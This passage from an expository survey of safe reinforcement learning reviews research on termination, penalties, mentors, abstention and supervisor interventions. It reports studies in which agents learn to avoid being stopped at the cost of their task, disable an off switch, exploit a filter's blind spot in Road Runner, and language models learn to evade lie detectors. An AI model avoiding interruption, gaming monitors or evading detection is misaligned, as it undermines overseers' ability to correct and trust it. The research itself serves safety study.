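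*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tests a similar method on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer collection of safety benchmarks. Its baselines include MPO, an algorithm run here without any constraint, and four methods designed to keep the total number of violations within a budget. Both versions of the survival-based method had substantially fewer violations than MPO across the benchmark and still earned competitive rewards. One version achieved the best overall balance between reward and violations.

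Results on individual tasks were less consistent. In PointGoal, where the permitted total cost is 25, neither version met the limit after a million training steps. After three million, one version had an average cost of 23.3, which is within the limit but well above zero. The spread was 11.4, so some runs probably exceeded the limit. In CarButton, the same version either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward when the researchers kept the strength of the deterrent fixed.

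The paper traces such failures to how the two approaches count violations. A budget gives every violation the same weight, while the survival-based method removes a share of the remaining reward for each one, so later violations matter less. At λ = 0.2, twenty violations of size 1 leave the agent with 1.8% of its later reward, and another twenty can remove only that 1.8%. One policy can therefore commit far more violations than another and have almost the same chance of survival. The two measures agreed most closely on the Ant and HalfCheetah tasks.

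The same researchers trained three simulated human bodies, with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, to walk within limits on speed, joint torque and the force on the ground. They ran the method three times on each body and compared it with a specialized method that adjusts the reward during training. The two methods produced similarly human-like gaits. For the most complex body, the gait stayed close to human measurements for 62.9% of the cycle, compared with 64.6% for the specialized method.

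In a simplified version of this task with only a limit on speed, the researchers varied λ from 0.05 to 1. The choice of λ mainly affected early training, and the robot ended up behaving similarly across these values. Even at λ = 1, a violation of size 1 leaves the agent with 37% of its later reward, so the method never cut off the learning signal as all-or-nothing termination did on Solo-12.

*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* applies CaT to a simulated spacecraft that must approach a tumbling piece of debris, grip it between two arms and stop its rotation. The spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials, and in the other five it didn't stop the rotation within 30 seconds. According to the paper, it also stayed within its limits on force, actuators and collisions. The highest contact force in a successful trial averaged 14.6 newtons, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so the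 20-newton limit is only about 1.3 standard deviations above the average.

Only a collision between the debris and the body of the spacecraft could end all reward. The researchers applied the limit on the debris's rotation only after contact, because the debris is already tumbling at the start and the rule would have removed reward from the first step.

The researchers found a related weakness in how CaT measures severity. CaT compares each violation with the largest recent violations of the same rule, wherever in the task they occurred. Suppose the spacecraft may drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second while gripping the debris, but approaches it at 0.1. The approach exceeds the limit by 0.09, so an excess of 0.01 during the grip counts as 11% of the maximum. With a cap of 0.25, the spacecraft loses about 3% of its later reward for a drift that could break the grip. The researchers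 replaced this limit with a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact. When violations of the tight limit are measured on their own scale and the cap is 0.5, the same drift can remove half of the later reward.

The researchers limited the arm's movement, rather than relying on lost reward, to prevent one kind of bad behaviour. A spacecraft can shorten its distance to the debris by grabbing it early and pulling, which sends the debris moving out of control. The program therefore reduces all arm commands almost to zero until the spacecraft is close. The researchers argue that a reward can discourage the early grab but can't rule it out, and that an agent exploring at random may discover the grab first and never give it up. Their study didn't compare termination with a plain penalty, so its high success rate is little evidence that termination works better.

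### Fewer violations, but rarely none

In four of these comparisons, the agents differed only in the reward for reaching the terminal state, and the harsher value always reduced violations.

| Experiment | Terminal rewards compared | Other effect of the harsher value |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, four robots | 0 and several penalties | slower learning |
| Nangue Tasse and colleagues, lava grid | from 0 to −5 | slower learning |
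| Nangue Tasse and colleagues, robot among hazards | −1 and a learned penalty | lower return |
| Sun and colleagues, tasks with an allowance | several values of rₑ | slightly lower return |

This is good evidence that, in practice, a penalty has an effect beyond that of termination. It doesn't show that termination alone has no effect, because a violation ended the episode for every agent in the table. The comparison with unconstrained MPO is more informative about the effect of termination, and in that comparison a partial loss of future reward clearly reduced violations.

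None of the methods reliably eliminated rule violations. The simulated lunar robot trained with CaT broke its speed limit 12% of the time because reaching the target was worth more than the reward it lost by speeding. The Solo-12 robot exceeded its torque limit only 0.5% of the time, but at 50 decisions per second that is about once every four seconds.

Most of these studies emphasize the finished controller, but far more violations occur during training. CaT trained 4,096 simulated robots on flat ground for about 197 million steps in total, or some 45 days of walking. Even if the robots had broken the torque limit as rarely as the finished controller does, they would have broken it on nearly a million steps. Thomas and colleagues do count violations from the start of training, and their results favour the penalty. But a penalty can reduce violations only after the agent has encountered one,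 in the simulator or in its own predictions.

All training took place in simulators that can restart after an accident. The researchers gave the program an exact definition of each violation, such as entering a lava square or touching the ground with its head. In several tasks, the robot had an incentive to avoid the violation even without the rule, so a harm that benefits the agent until someone stops it would be a harder test.

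### An experiment that could settle it

A more decisive experiment would give a simulated robot a safe route with a known reward r and a forbidden short cut that yields a reward g and then ends all reward. Researchers would set g below the break-even value in some conditions and above it in others. For each g, they would train the same algorithm with terminal rewards of 0, just below the calculated threshold, and ten times lower. They would add a control condition in which the short cut has no consequence, and give every agent the same number of training steps.

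The experiments would need to count violations during training and again afterwards, with random exploration switched off for the second count. If losing future reward is enough to deter violations, trained agents should avoid the short cut whenever g is below the break-even value, and adding a penalty should not change their final behaviour. If the penalty mainly speeds up learning, agents with and without it should behave alike after training but differ in how often they took the short cut during training. If agents still take the short cut after long training even though avoiding it is optimal, the problem lies in the learning algorithm.

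Another group of agents would get one life each, with no resets and no prior information about the shortcut. The share that takes the shortcut at the first opportunity should be the same whatever the terminal reward is, because none of these agents has received that reward yet.

The experiment would also need more runs than most of these studies used. If the standard deviation of the number of violations between runs were half the average, detecting a 30% difference with 80% probability would take about 44 runs per condition. With five runs, as in the experiments of Thomas and colleagues, researchers would have the same chance of detecting a penalty's effect only if it prevented nearly 90% of violations.

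## Learning caution without the fatal experience

An agent with one life and no information about a fatal shortcut can avoid it only by luck. To do better, it needs information from a source other than its own fatal mistake. One method gives the agent a partial model of its surroundings, and several others give it a mentor. The only help another method provides is the option of doing nothing.

### Keeping a way back

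An agent that never goes anywhere it might not be able to return from will avoid absorbing zero-reward states along with every other trap. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) turns this idea into a constraint on exploration.

The agent starts in a home state with a belief about how its environment might work. Suppose that a recall signal arrives at a random time T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

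P(the agent gets home after a recall at time T) ≥ δ

The probability averages over the agent's belief as well as over chance events. A model helicopter that explores with δ = 0.98 has at least a 98% chance of landing safely when its owner calls off the flight. Among the δ-safe policies, the agent picks the one it expects to yield the most reward and new information.

Moldovan and Abbeel show why simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of safe states isn't enough, because a state may be safe to pass through once but not repeatedly. Knowing that some way back exists isn't enough either. If the way back is either up or left, and the agent can't tell which, it may choose wrongly. Averaging over the possible environments is also misleading. Suppose a rover either can or can't climb a certain slope, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so at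 least one of ten attempts will almost certainly succeed. But the rover's real chance of getting out is still 50%, however often it tries.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It still uses the averaged model, but subtracts a correction for uncertainty at every step. In one of their grid examples, the agent can step down to a square from which it can return for four of the five possible heights of an unseen neighbouring square. The true chance of return is 80%, but the method doubles the 20% risk of getting stuck and so counts the chance of return as 60%. The agent therefore avoids some exploration that the designer would have allowed.

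Their main test simulates a Mars rover that can drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it can enter a crater and never get out. The rover explored an area of 2 km by 1 km for 15,000 steps. The table shows how much its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
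| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than half as much as even the most cautious rover in the table. Without the correction, a rover that required a 98% chance of return in the averaged model did as badly as the unconstrained one. When the required chance was 100%, the rover could not explore at all.

The rover could avoid craters it had never entered because it started with height data from orbit and could measure slopes before driving onto them. Moldovan and Abbeel consider being able to learn about an action before taking it critical for safety. The constraint does not protect the agent from a danger that its belief rules out. The permitted risk can also add up over one life, because the algorithm plans again after every step and treats its current position as the new home.

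### Leaving exploration to a mentor

A designer may not have a map to give the agent. Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, an agent that assumes only that its environment is computable. Mentee does not explore on its own. At each step, it hands control to a mentor with probability β, which is higher when it expects to learn more. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected return under its current beliefs.

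Mentee has beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy. The information gain from a stretch of experience measures how far that experience shifts these beliefs. If Vₘ,ₖ is the gain that Mentee expected, k steps ago, from m steps under the mentor's control, then

β = Σₘ Σₖ min(1, (η/m) · Vₘ,ₖ) / (m²(m+1))

where k runs from 0 to m − 1 and η sets how readily Mentee defers. For each m there are m equal weights that add up to 1/(m(m+1)), and over all m these sum to 1, so β never exceeds 1. Including the estimates from recent steps means that a reason to watch the mentor for five steps keeps β up for all five.

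Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, both with probability 1. First, β goes to 0, so Mentee eventually almost never needs the mentor. This is because Mentee would gain infinite information if β stayed above some fixed level forever, but its initial uncertainty is finite. Second, Mentee's value in the long run is at least as high as the mentor's. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and would change its behaviour if its own policy earned less. The proofs require that Mentee's initial beliefs give some probability to the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, and that its effective horizon stays bounded.

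The second guarantee, like asymptotic optimality, doesn't measure the reward lost by falling into a trap, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over in Mentee's current situation. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee explores safely. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may still generalize badly and destroy itself.

In the 10 × 10 grid with traps, an approximate version of Mentee did better than the asymptotically optimal agents. Its mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee also earned more reward on average than the mentor, while deferring to it on about 7% of steps.

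The traps gave −30 forever, so the experiment doesn't show how Mentee would treat a zero-reward state. Mentee initially assumed that each cell had a one-in-four chance of being a trap, which made unfamiliar cells very unattractive. If the traps had given 0 instead, an agent that entered a trap before finding a dispenser would have lost only its chance of finding a dispenser later. An agent that hadn't yet found one might then have entered unfamiliar cells without waiting for the mentor.

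Cohen and colleagues think it is better to let the agent explore and have the mentor block dangerous actions if the mentor can recognize danger as it arises. But a mentor may avoid a long and dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognize the danger when the agent starts on it. Mentee benefits from the mentor's habits even when the mentor would fail to recognize the danger.

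### Taking only actions the mentor has taken

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) restricts the agent's own choices as well. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor never does anything unsafe, the agent won't either.

Kosoy derives a regret bound for an agent that relies on human help to avoid traps, and knows of no earlier bound for such an agent. The bound does not assume that the environment is free of traps or that the agent gets resets. Unlike Mentee's guarantee, it counts the reward lost by entering a trap.

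The mentor can be mediocre. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* summarizes Kosoy's condition as requiring the mentor to take only safe actions and to have some chance of taking the best one. The agent's average regret then goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, even if the mentor's doesn't. Suppose the mentor chooses the best action in some state 10% of the time. The agent has to watch the mentor there ten times on average to see that action, but can then take it every time.

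The result covers only finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states, and the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. A delivery robot with a camera never receives exactly the same image twice, so it would never encounter a state in which it had already watched the mentor.

The condition that the mentor takes only safe actions is also strict. If an action is fatal 1% of the time, a careless mentor may take it and survive. The agent would then treat the action as permitted and might repeat it until it proved fatal.

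### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* lets the agent apply what it learned in one state to similar ones, so it can learn even when states never repeat. Each state is a list of n numbers, so the agent can measure the distance between two states.

The paper begins with an agent whose only aim is to survive T steps. If μₜ(s, a) is the probability that action a in state s avoids catastrophe at step t, the agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product

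μ₁(s₁, a₁) × μ₂(s₂, a₂) × … × μ_T(s_T, a_T)

The agent never observes these probabilities. Its only feedback comes from asking the mentor, which shows it the mentor's action in the current state. To let the agent use this feedback in other states, the paper assumes "local generalization", which means that if the agent is in state s and copies what the mentor would do in s′, its chance of survival differs from that of the mentor's action in s by at most L times the distance between the two states.

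The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do. If it has a record of the mentor taking that action in a state less than a distance ε away, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the answer. It also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions.

A wrong prediction in a familiar state therefore adds at most Lε to the risk. The paper sets ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), so a longer run requires a closer match. Suppose n is 2 and the run lasts a million steps. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the algorithm makes about 10 wrong predictions, each adding at most 0.01L, for a total of at most 0.1L. In a run of a trillion steps, it makes about 100 wrong predictions, but each adds at most 0.0001L, so the total is at most 0.01L. The added risk over the whole run goes to 0 as the planned length grows.

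The same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. A catastrophe can cost the agent its reward on all T steps, so the regret is at most roughly T times the added risk. Up to a constant factor, the bounds are

regret: L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

queries: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ])

Here d measures the complexity of the set of policies the mentor might follow, σ measures how widely chance spreads the states, and D is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits. If D stays bounded, both totals grow more slowly than T, so the regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to 0. The bounds require the agent to observe the full state and to know a set of policies that includes the mentor's.

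Regret here compares the agent with the mentor instead of the best policy, but it still includes the reward lost by entering a zero state.

The algorithm doesn't use rewards, so replacing the zero with a penalty of 1,000 wouldn't change any of the agent's actions. The agent's caution comes entirely from the mentor and the measure of distance.

The exponent makes the guarantee weak when the number of state dimensions, n, is large. Ignoring the other factors, the regret per step falls to 0.1 after 10^(2n+2) steps, which is a million steps for n = 2 and 10²² for n = 10. Each extra dimension multiplies the number of steps by 100. The paper acknowledges that for large n the bounds are "only barely sublinear" and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It suggests that starting with recorded data could help considerably, because the agent would not have to ask questions across the whole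 state space.

### Declining to act

A mentor may not be available, and supervising every agent may become impractical as their number grows. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act.

At each step, the agent receives an input x, a list of n numbers drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The agent can abstain for a reward of 0 or commit to a policy it learned earlier. Committing brings a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. The policy works at the origin, which represents familiar conditions, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. An input's distance from the origin therefore limits how badly the policy can do on that input.

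If the average distance of the inputs from the origin is infinite, which can happen when extreme inputs are common enough, there are rewards for which an agent that always commits on its first step has infinite expected regret. But if every input lies at distance T, no agent can guarantee that its regret per step goes to 0, because it can't find out whether the policy works there without trying it. An agent that never commits misses a reward of 1 on every step if the policy works everywhere, while a single attempt adds about LT to its regret if the policy fails far from the origin.

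The algorithm therefore always abstains when the input lies farther from the origin than about ln T. It divides the region inside that radius into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there does harm on average. After that, it never commits in that cube again. Up to a constant factor, its expected regret is at most

(L + v) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · q

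where v reflects the noise in the rewards and q is the probability that an input lies beyond the radius ln T. The power of T comes from the number of cubes, which grows exponentially with n. Considering only that power, the regret per step falls to 0.1 after 10^(n+2) steps, so each extra dimension multiplies the time by 10. The logarithm makes this much worse. For n = 10 and a trillion steps, the factor (ln T)^(n+1) is about 7 × 10¹⁵, so the bound guarantees nothing useful.

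Liaw and Plaut compare the algorithm with a standard one that explores without caution, in simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 steps. The standard algorithm does well when extreme inputs are very rare or harmless. When they are common and the policy fails on them, it does extremely badly, while the cautious algorithm learns where to commit. When extreme inputs are this common, about 5% of all inputs lie beyond the cautious algorithm's radius, so it gives up about 5% of the available reward if the policy turns out to work everywhere.

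The agent still learns from its own mistakes, but only from those whose size it can bound in advance. Inside the radius, a single mistake can be as large as about L · ln T. If the mistakes are injuries, the agent causes some in every harmful cube it tries.

Liaw and Plaut point out that their model has no inescapable traps, since an agent can make up for any single loss in a long enough run. Their result therefore doesn't apply to a zero state. Abstaining forever gives the same return as a zero state, so an agent whose only safe option is to abstain would lose nothing by entering one. In this model, the incentive for caution comes from large negative rewards, which amount to an explicit penalty.

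### When the assumptions fail

An agent that learns from an unsafe mentor can become unsafe too. Cohen and colleagues recommend choosing a mentor suited to the danger in question, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. The bound in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* also holds for a bad mentor, but it only guarantees that the agent does nearly as well as that mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of a fatal accident over the run, the agent may have that risk plus any risk from its own errors.

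The mentor also has to answer in time. With n = 2 and a million steps, the bound allows about 100,000 questions if all its other factors equal 1. At that rate, a delivery robot that makes one decision per second would ask a question about every ten seconds for nearly 12 days. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover couldn't rely on a mentor this way, because signals between Earth and Mars took 16.6 minutes in their scenario, so it needed a way to judge the terrain by itself.

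An agent needs a good measure of similarity to ask for help at the right times. The paper's example is a spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rises sharply at 3 mm, a spot of 3.1 mm isn't really similar to one of 3 mm. For the delivery robot, an image of an empty street may differ by only a few pixels from one in which a child's foot shows behind a parked car. If the robot compares pixels, it drives on without asking. But if its measure reacts to every shadow, it treats every street as unfamiliar and asks for help constantly.

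Without local generalization, no algorithm can guarantee avoiding catastrophe while asking the mentor few questions, even if the mentor's policy is simple and the states are well spread out. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant state it has asked about, not a full description of what makes states similar. But the algorithm must compute that distance perfectly, which the paper compares to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector remains a major open problem.

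Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. A car that stops steering on a motorway may kill somebody, and a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation. If every available action might be fatal and the agent can't tell which ones are, it faces the "Heaven or Hell" problem again. Asking for help avoids this problem only if the agent can wait safely for the answer.

Some earlier methods also assume a safe fallback action, but Liaw and Plaut note that these methods generally also need the damage from any one step to be bounded and the fallback to stay within the safety limit by a known margin. The agent can then take some risks and compensate by using the fallback often enough. This works for a limit on wear or energy use, but not for death, because no number of safe steps can make up for it.

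A designer can sometimes give the agent a harmless default by limiting what it can do. A delivery robot that never moves faster than walking pace can stop almost anywhere without hurting anyone, so stopping can be its default whenever it is unsure.

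## Whether the agent avoids the harm or only what triggers the zero

A delivery robot can knock over a small child even at walking pace. The collision doesn't damage the robot, so it keeps earning reward unless somebody stops it. If its operator scraps any robot seen hurting someone, the robot loses future reward for an injury only if somebody sees it.

### Natural and imposed zero states

A zero state is natural if it follows physically from the harm, as when a walking robot falls and can't get up. It is imposed if an observer or a rule ends the agent's reward after detecting some event, called the trigger. Training then teaches the agent to avoid the trigger, which may leave out some harm and include some harmless acts.

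Natural zero states mostly deter the agent from damaging itself. A car that hits a wall wrecks itself, but one that hits a cyclist may be able to keep driving and earning reward. To deter harm to other people, a designer therefore usually has to impose a zero state and choose what triggers it.

Ending a run can also teach an agent unintended things. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) aimed to have agents learn only from people's judgments of their behaviour. It found that runs ending in a fall or death revealed information about the task even though the agent couldn't see its reward, so it removed such endings and mostly added penalties instead.

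*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) isolates the effect when a supervisor imposes the ending. The experiments started with a partly trained controller for a simulated lunar lander, and a simulated supervisor pressed an emergency stop when it flew badly. In one test, the lander received no penalty for a stop and was rewarded only for flying like the original controller, so its behaviour should have stayed the same. But the program treated each stop as a termination, after which the future was worth 0. The lander learned to avoid stops, and its success rate at landing collapsed. The paper's explanation is that a stopped agent can't collect any other reward. Losing future reward was therefore enough by itself to make the lander avoid being stopped, at the expense of landing.

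### When being caught ends only the current task

Suppose an agent receives a series of tasks. Honest work succeeds 20% of the time and earns a reward of 1 when it does. A harmful shortcut also earns 1, unless an observer catches the agent, which happens half the time and reduces the reward to 0. If each task stands alone, the shortcut has an expected reward of 0.5, compared with 0.2 for honest work. Being caught is no worse for the agent than failing honestly, since both score 0.

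Now suppose that being caught also ends all later tasks. At γ = 0.9, honest work is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. An agent that always takes the shortcut earns 0.5 on average per task and has a 50% chance of reaching the next one, so its policy is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.91. Honest work is now the better choice, even though the observer is no more likely to catch the shortcut.

In general, if honest work succeeds with probability q, a permanent zero makes honesty optimal when the chance of detection exceeds

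1 − q/(1 − γ + γq)

The table gives the detection rate that makes honesty optimal when q is 20%.

| γ | Zero for the current task only | Zero for all later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 29% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 4% |

The last column applies only if the agent's objective covers the whole series of tasks. A developer might withdraw a system from service after catching it, but if training computed a separate return for each task, the system would have learned to value only the current task.

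False alarms weaken the permanent zero as a deterrent because they reduce the future reward an honest agent can expect to keep. Suppose the observer mistakes honest work for the shortcut 10% of the time, and each time withholds the reward and ends all later tasks. At γ = 0.9, the value of honest work then falls from 2 to 0.95, barely more than the shortcut's 0.91. With 11% false alarms, the shortcut is worth more than honest work.

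Harm that the observer misses is a worse problem. If the agent has another shortcut that always goes unnoticed, taking it every time is worth 10, five times as much as honest work. A penalty of a million for being caught wouldn't change this, since the agent would never receive it. The dispute between a plain zero and an explicit penalty therefore matters only for harm that has some chance of setting off the trigger.

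Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a similar choice in language models, with each answer as a separate episode. They assigned a reward of 2 to a deceptive answer that a lie detector missed, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a deceptive answer that it caught. At a fixed detection rate above one third, truthful answers earn a higher average reward than deceptive ones. Models trained with GRPO became honest only if the detector caught enough lies or the training kept them close enough to the original model.

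### Triggers that don't match the harm

In another lunar lander experiment, the supervisor stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, so it never landed. Raising the penalty for a stop wouldn't have helped, because an agent that never approaches the ground is never stopped.

Pronovost and colleagues point out that a rule against one kind of behaviour leaves many other policies open, most of which may be useless. Their method, RIFT, narrows the options by also rewarding the agent for resembling its original controller. It also treats a stop as a truncation, so the agent loses 1 point instead of all its future reward. With the same trigger, an agent trained with RIFT learned to land. But when the trigger depended only on horizontal measurements, the lander sometimes crashed into the ground, a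 failure that trigger didn't cover.

The researchers also tried triggers that prohibited some of the expert's normal landings. RIFT adapted by descending more slowly than the expert, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. Punishing harmless behaviour only slowed the landing here, but an agent with no acceptable alternative would have had to give up the task.

Random errors did less damage. In these tests, the supervisor stopped the lander when its action was much worse than the best available action, and the researchers measured how often the trained lander succeeded without supervision.

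| Error | RIFT | Trained only to avoid stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 66% |
| Supervisor misses 90% of bad steps | 99% | 45% |
| Supervisor misses 99% of bad steps | 95% | 20% |
| False stop in 80% of good runs | 92% | 47% |
| False stop in 98% of good runs | 78% | 43% |

A supervisor who misses 99% of bad steps still has a 63% chance of stopping a lander that flies badly for 100 steps. A missed stop also lets the agent keep learning, whereas a false stop ends the run before the agent can see what would have followed. But the experiments used no human supervisors, and the errors did not depend on what the lander did. If a supervisor always misses the same kind of harm, the agent never gets the chance to learn from being stopped for it.

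Systematic errors had a much larger effect in *Trial without Error* (2017), which trained a filter on 20,000 labelled frames from the video game *Road Runner* to block actions that would get the player killed. An early version worked at first, but after 16 million frames of training the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had found a way to score points by dying in a situation that the filter apparently misjudged. A shorter evaluation would have missed the problem. The researchers corrected labelling mistakes and retrained the filter, and a later version was more successful.

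### An observer whose limits the agent has to infer

People rarely stop an agent at a fixed limit. A passenger may tolerate one sudden lane change but not five in a minute. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, describe such situations with a termination Markov decision process. Every action has a cost that the agent can't observe. The cost can be negative, since good driving may make up for an earlier mistake. If the costs so far add up to C, the observer stops the agent with probability

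ρ(C) = 1/(1 + e^(b − C))

where b sets the observer's patience. The agent then receives 0 until the end of the episode. In the paper's simulations b is 6, so the chance of a stop at each decision is 0.25% when C is 0, 4.7% when C is 3 and 50% when C is 6.

The agent has to infer the costs from when the observer stops it and when the observer does nothing. An algorithm called TermCRL finds the costs that best explain what has happened so far. It then lowers its cost estimates for actions it has rarely tried, raises their estimated rewards, and plans as if both were true. It therefore keeps trying unfamiliar actions until the evidence shows that they aren't worthwhile. The possible error in an action's estimated cost shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, and the total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. This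 guarantee depends on resets, because the agent learns the observer's limits partly by exceeding them.

An agent learns little from an observer who rarely stops it. When the chance of a stop is near 50%, a small additional cost raises that chance about 100 times as much as when it is near 0.25%. The regret bound therefore gets worse when stops are almost certain or almost impossible.

For larger problems, Tennenholtz and colleagues use neural networks in a method called TermPG. Three networks estimate the cost of each recent action, and the policy receives the sum of the lowest estimates as an additional input. The estimated chance of avoiding a stop takes the place of a constant discount factor:

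Q(s, a, C) = r + (1 − ρ(C)) · E[Q(s′, a′, C′)]

Here C′ is the total cost after the next action. As the observer loses patience, future reward counts for less, so the agent has a reason to avoid costly actions even without an explicit penalty.

TermPG was tested in a driving game on an endless five-lane road, where the agent earns reward for overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger objects to the agent collecting coins. In the other, a model of human reactions decides when to stop the car. The data for this model came from five people who watched recorded drives and stopped the agent 512 times for "continual discomfort". The table gives the average reward over five training runs.

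| Method | Coins | Human reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Ordinary, with a fixed penalty for a stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG, with a fixed penalty for a stop | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| TermPG, with a penalty for estimated costs | 6.0 | 11.8 |

A fixed penalty raised the ordinary algorithm's reward but didn't help TermPG, which already estimated how likely a stop was. This suggests that a penalty works partly by making up for an algorithm's failure to predict the zero state. The evidence is limited, though. In four simplified Atari games, the fixed penalty raised TermPG's reward in one and lowered it in three. The paper also says that TermPG doubled the reward of the best ordinary variant in the coin test, but TermPG's 8.7 is only 47% more than the variant's 5.9. The scores measure reward, so they don't show how many coins the agent still collected.

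The human supervisors often stopped the car for changing lanes back and forth for no apparent reason, which is unpleasant but not necessarily dangerous. Tennenholtz and colleagues note that a passenger may also perceive safe driving as dangerous, because autonomous vehicles have different capabilities from human drivers. They stress that avoiding termination is compatible with earning reward, since an agent that runs longer can earn more. But the agent learns from the stops to keep the passenger calm, so a car that follows the vehicle ahead too closely, but smoothly, might never trigger one.

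### Overriding an action instead of ending the run

A supervisor can also replace a dangerous action with a safe one and let the run continue. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines how this affects what different algorithms learn.

Q-learning credits each outcome to the action that took place, and its estimates leave out both future overrides and future random exploration. Langlois and Everitt prove that it learns the policy that would be optimal if nobody intervened, provided that every action takes place often enough in every state. SARSA learns the same policy if its updates use the next action the agent chose, even when that action was overridden. If they use the next action that took place, its estimates account for future overrides but not for an override of the current choice. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the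 total reward they earn, so they account for every override. Algorithms that account for overrides can acquire an incentive to avoid interruption itself.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless it disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

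| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| SARSA, using its own next choice | no | yes |
| SARSA, using the actual next action | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

None of the algorithms did well in both cases, because each one either ignores all changes to its actions or accounts for all of them, whether a supervisor or the whisky causes them. Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment, so that even Q-learning learns to expect it.

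A third test rewarded the agent for exploiting a flaw in its task, but a supervisor aborted the real task if the agent used the exploit in a simulation. Q-learning kept attempting the exploit, and the supervisor consistently caught it. Langlois and Everitt consider this behavior arguably preferable to earning more by adapting to the checks, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

Overriding the agent and ending its reward therefore have different weaknesses. If a supervisor replaces every attempt to drive across the playground, nobody gets hurt, but a Q-learning robot gains no reason to avoid the playground and may cross it once the supervisor has gone. If the supervisor ends the run instead, even a Q-learning robot takes the lost reward into account, because the ending is part of the environment it learns about. This gives the robot a reason to avoid the playground, but also a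 reason to avoid being stopped, like the average-reward agents of Turner and colleagues.

### An agent that prefers its own termination

A tripwire is a condition that makes an AI system shut down if the system violates it. Martin and colleagues doubt that anyone could stop a sufficiently intelligent agent from subverting a tripwire, so they tentatively propose negative rewards, which would lead an agent to end its own existence.

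The detection example illustrates one form of the safety risk they concede. If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward but leaves the zero state at 0, honest work is worth −18 at γ = 0.9. The harmful shortcut is worth −10 if the observer never catches it and −2 if the observer always does, so better detection makes the harmful action more attractive.
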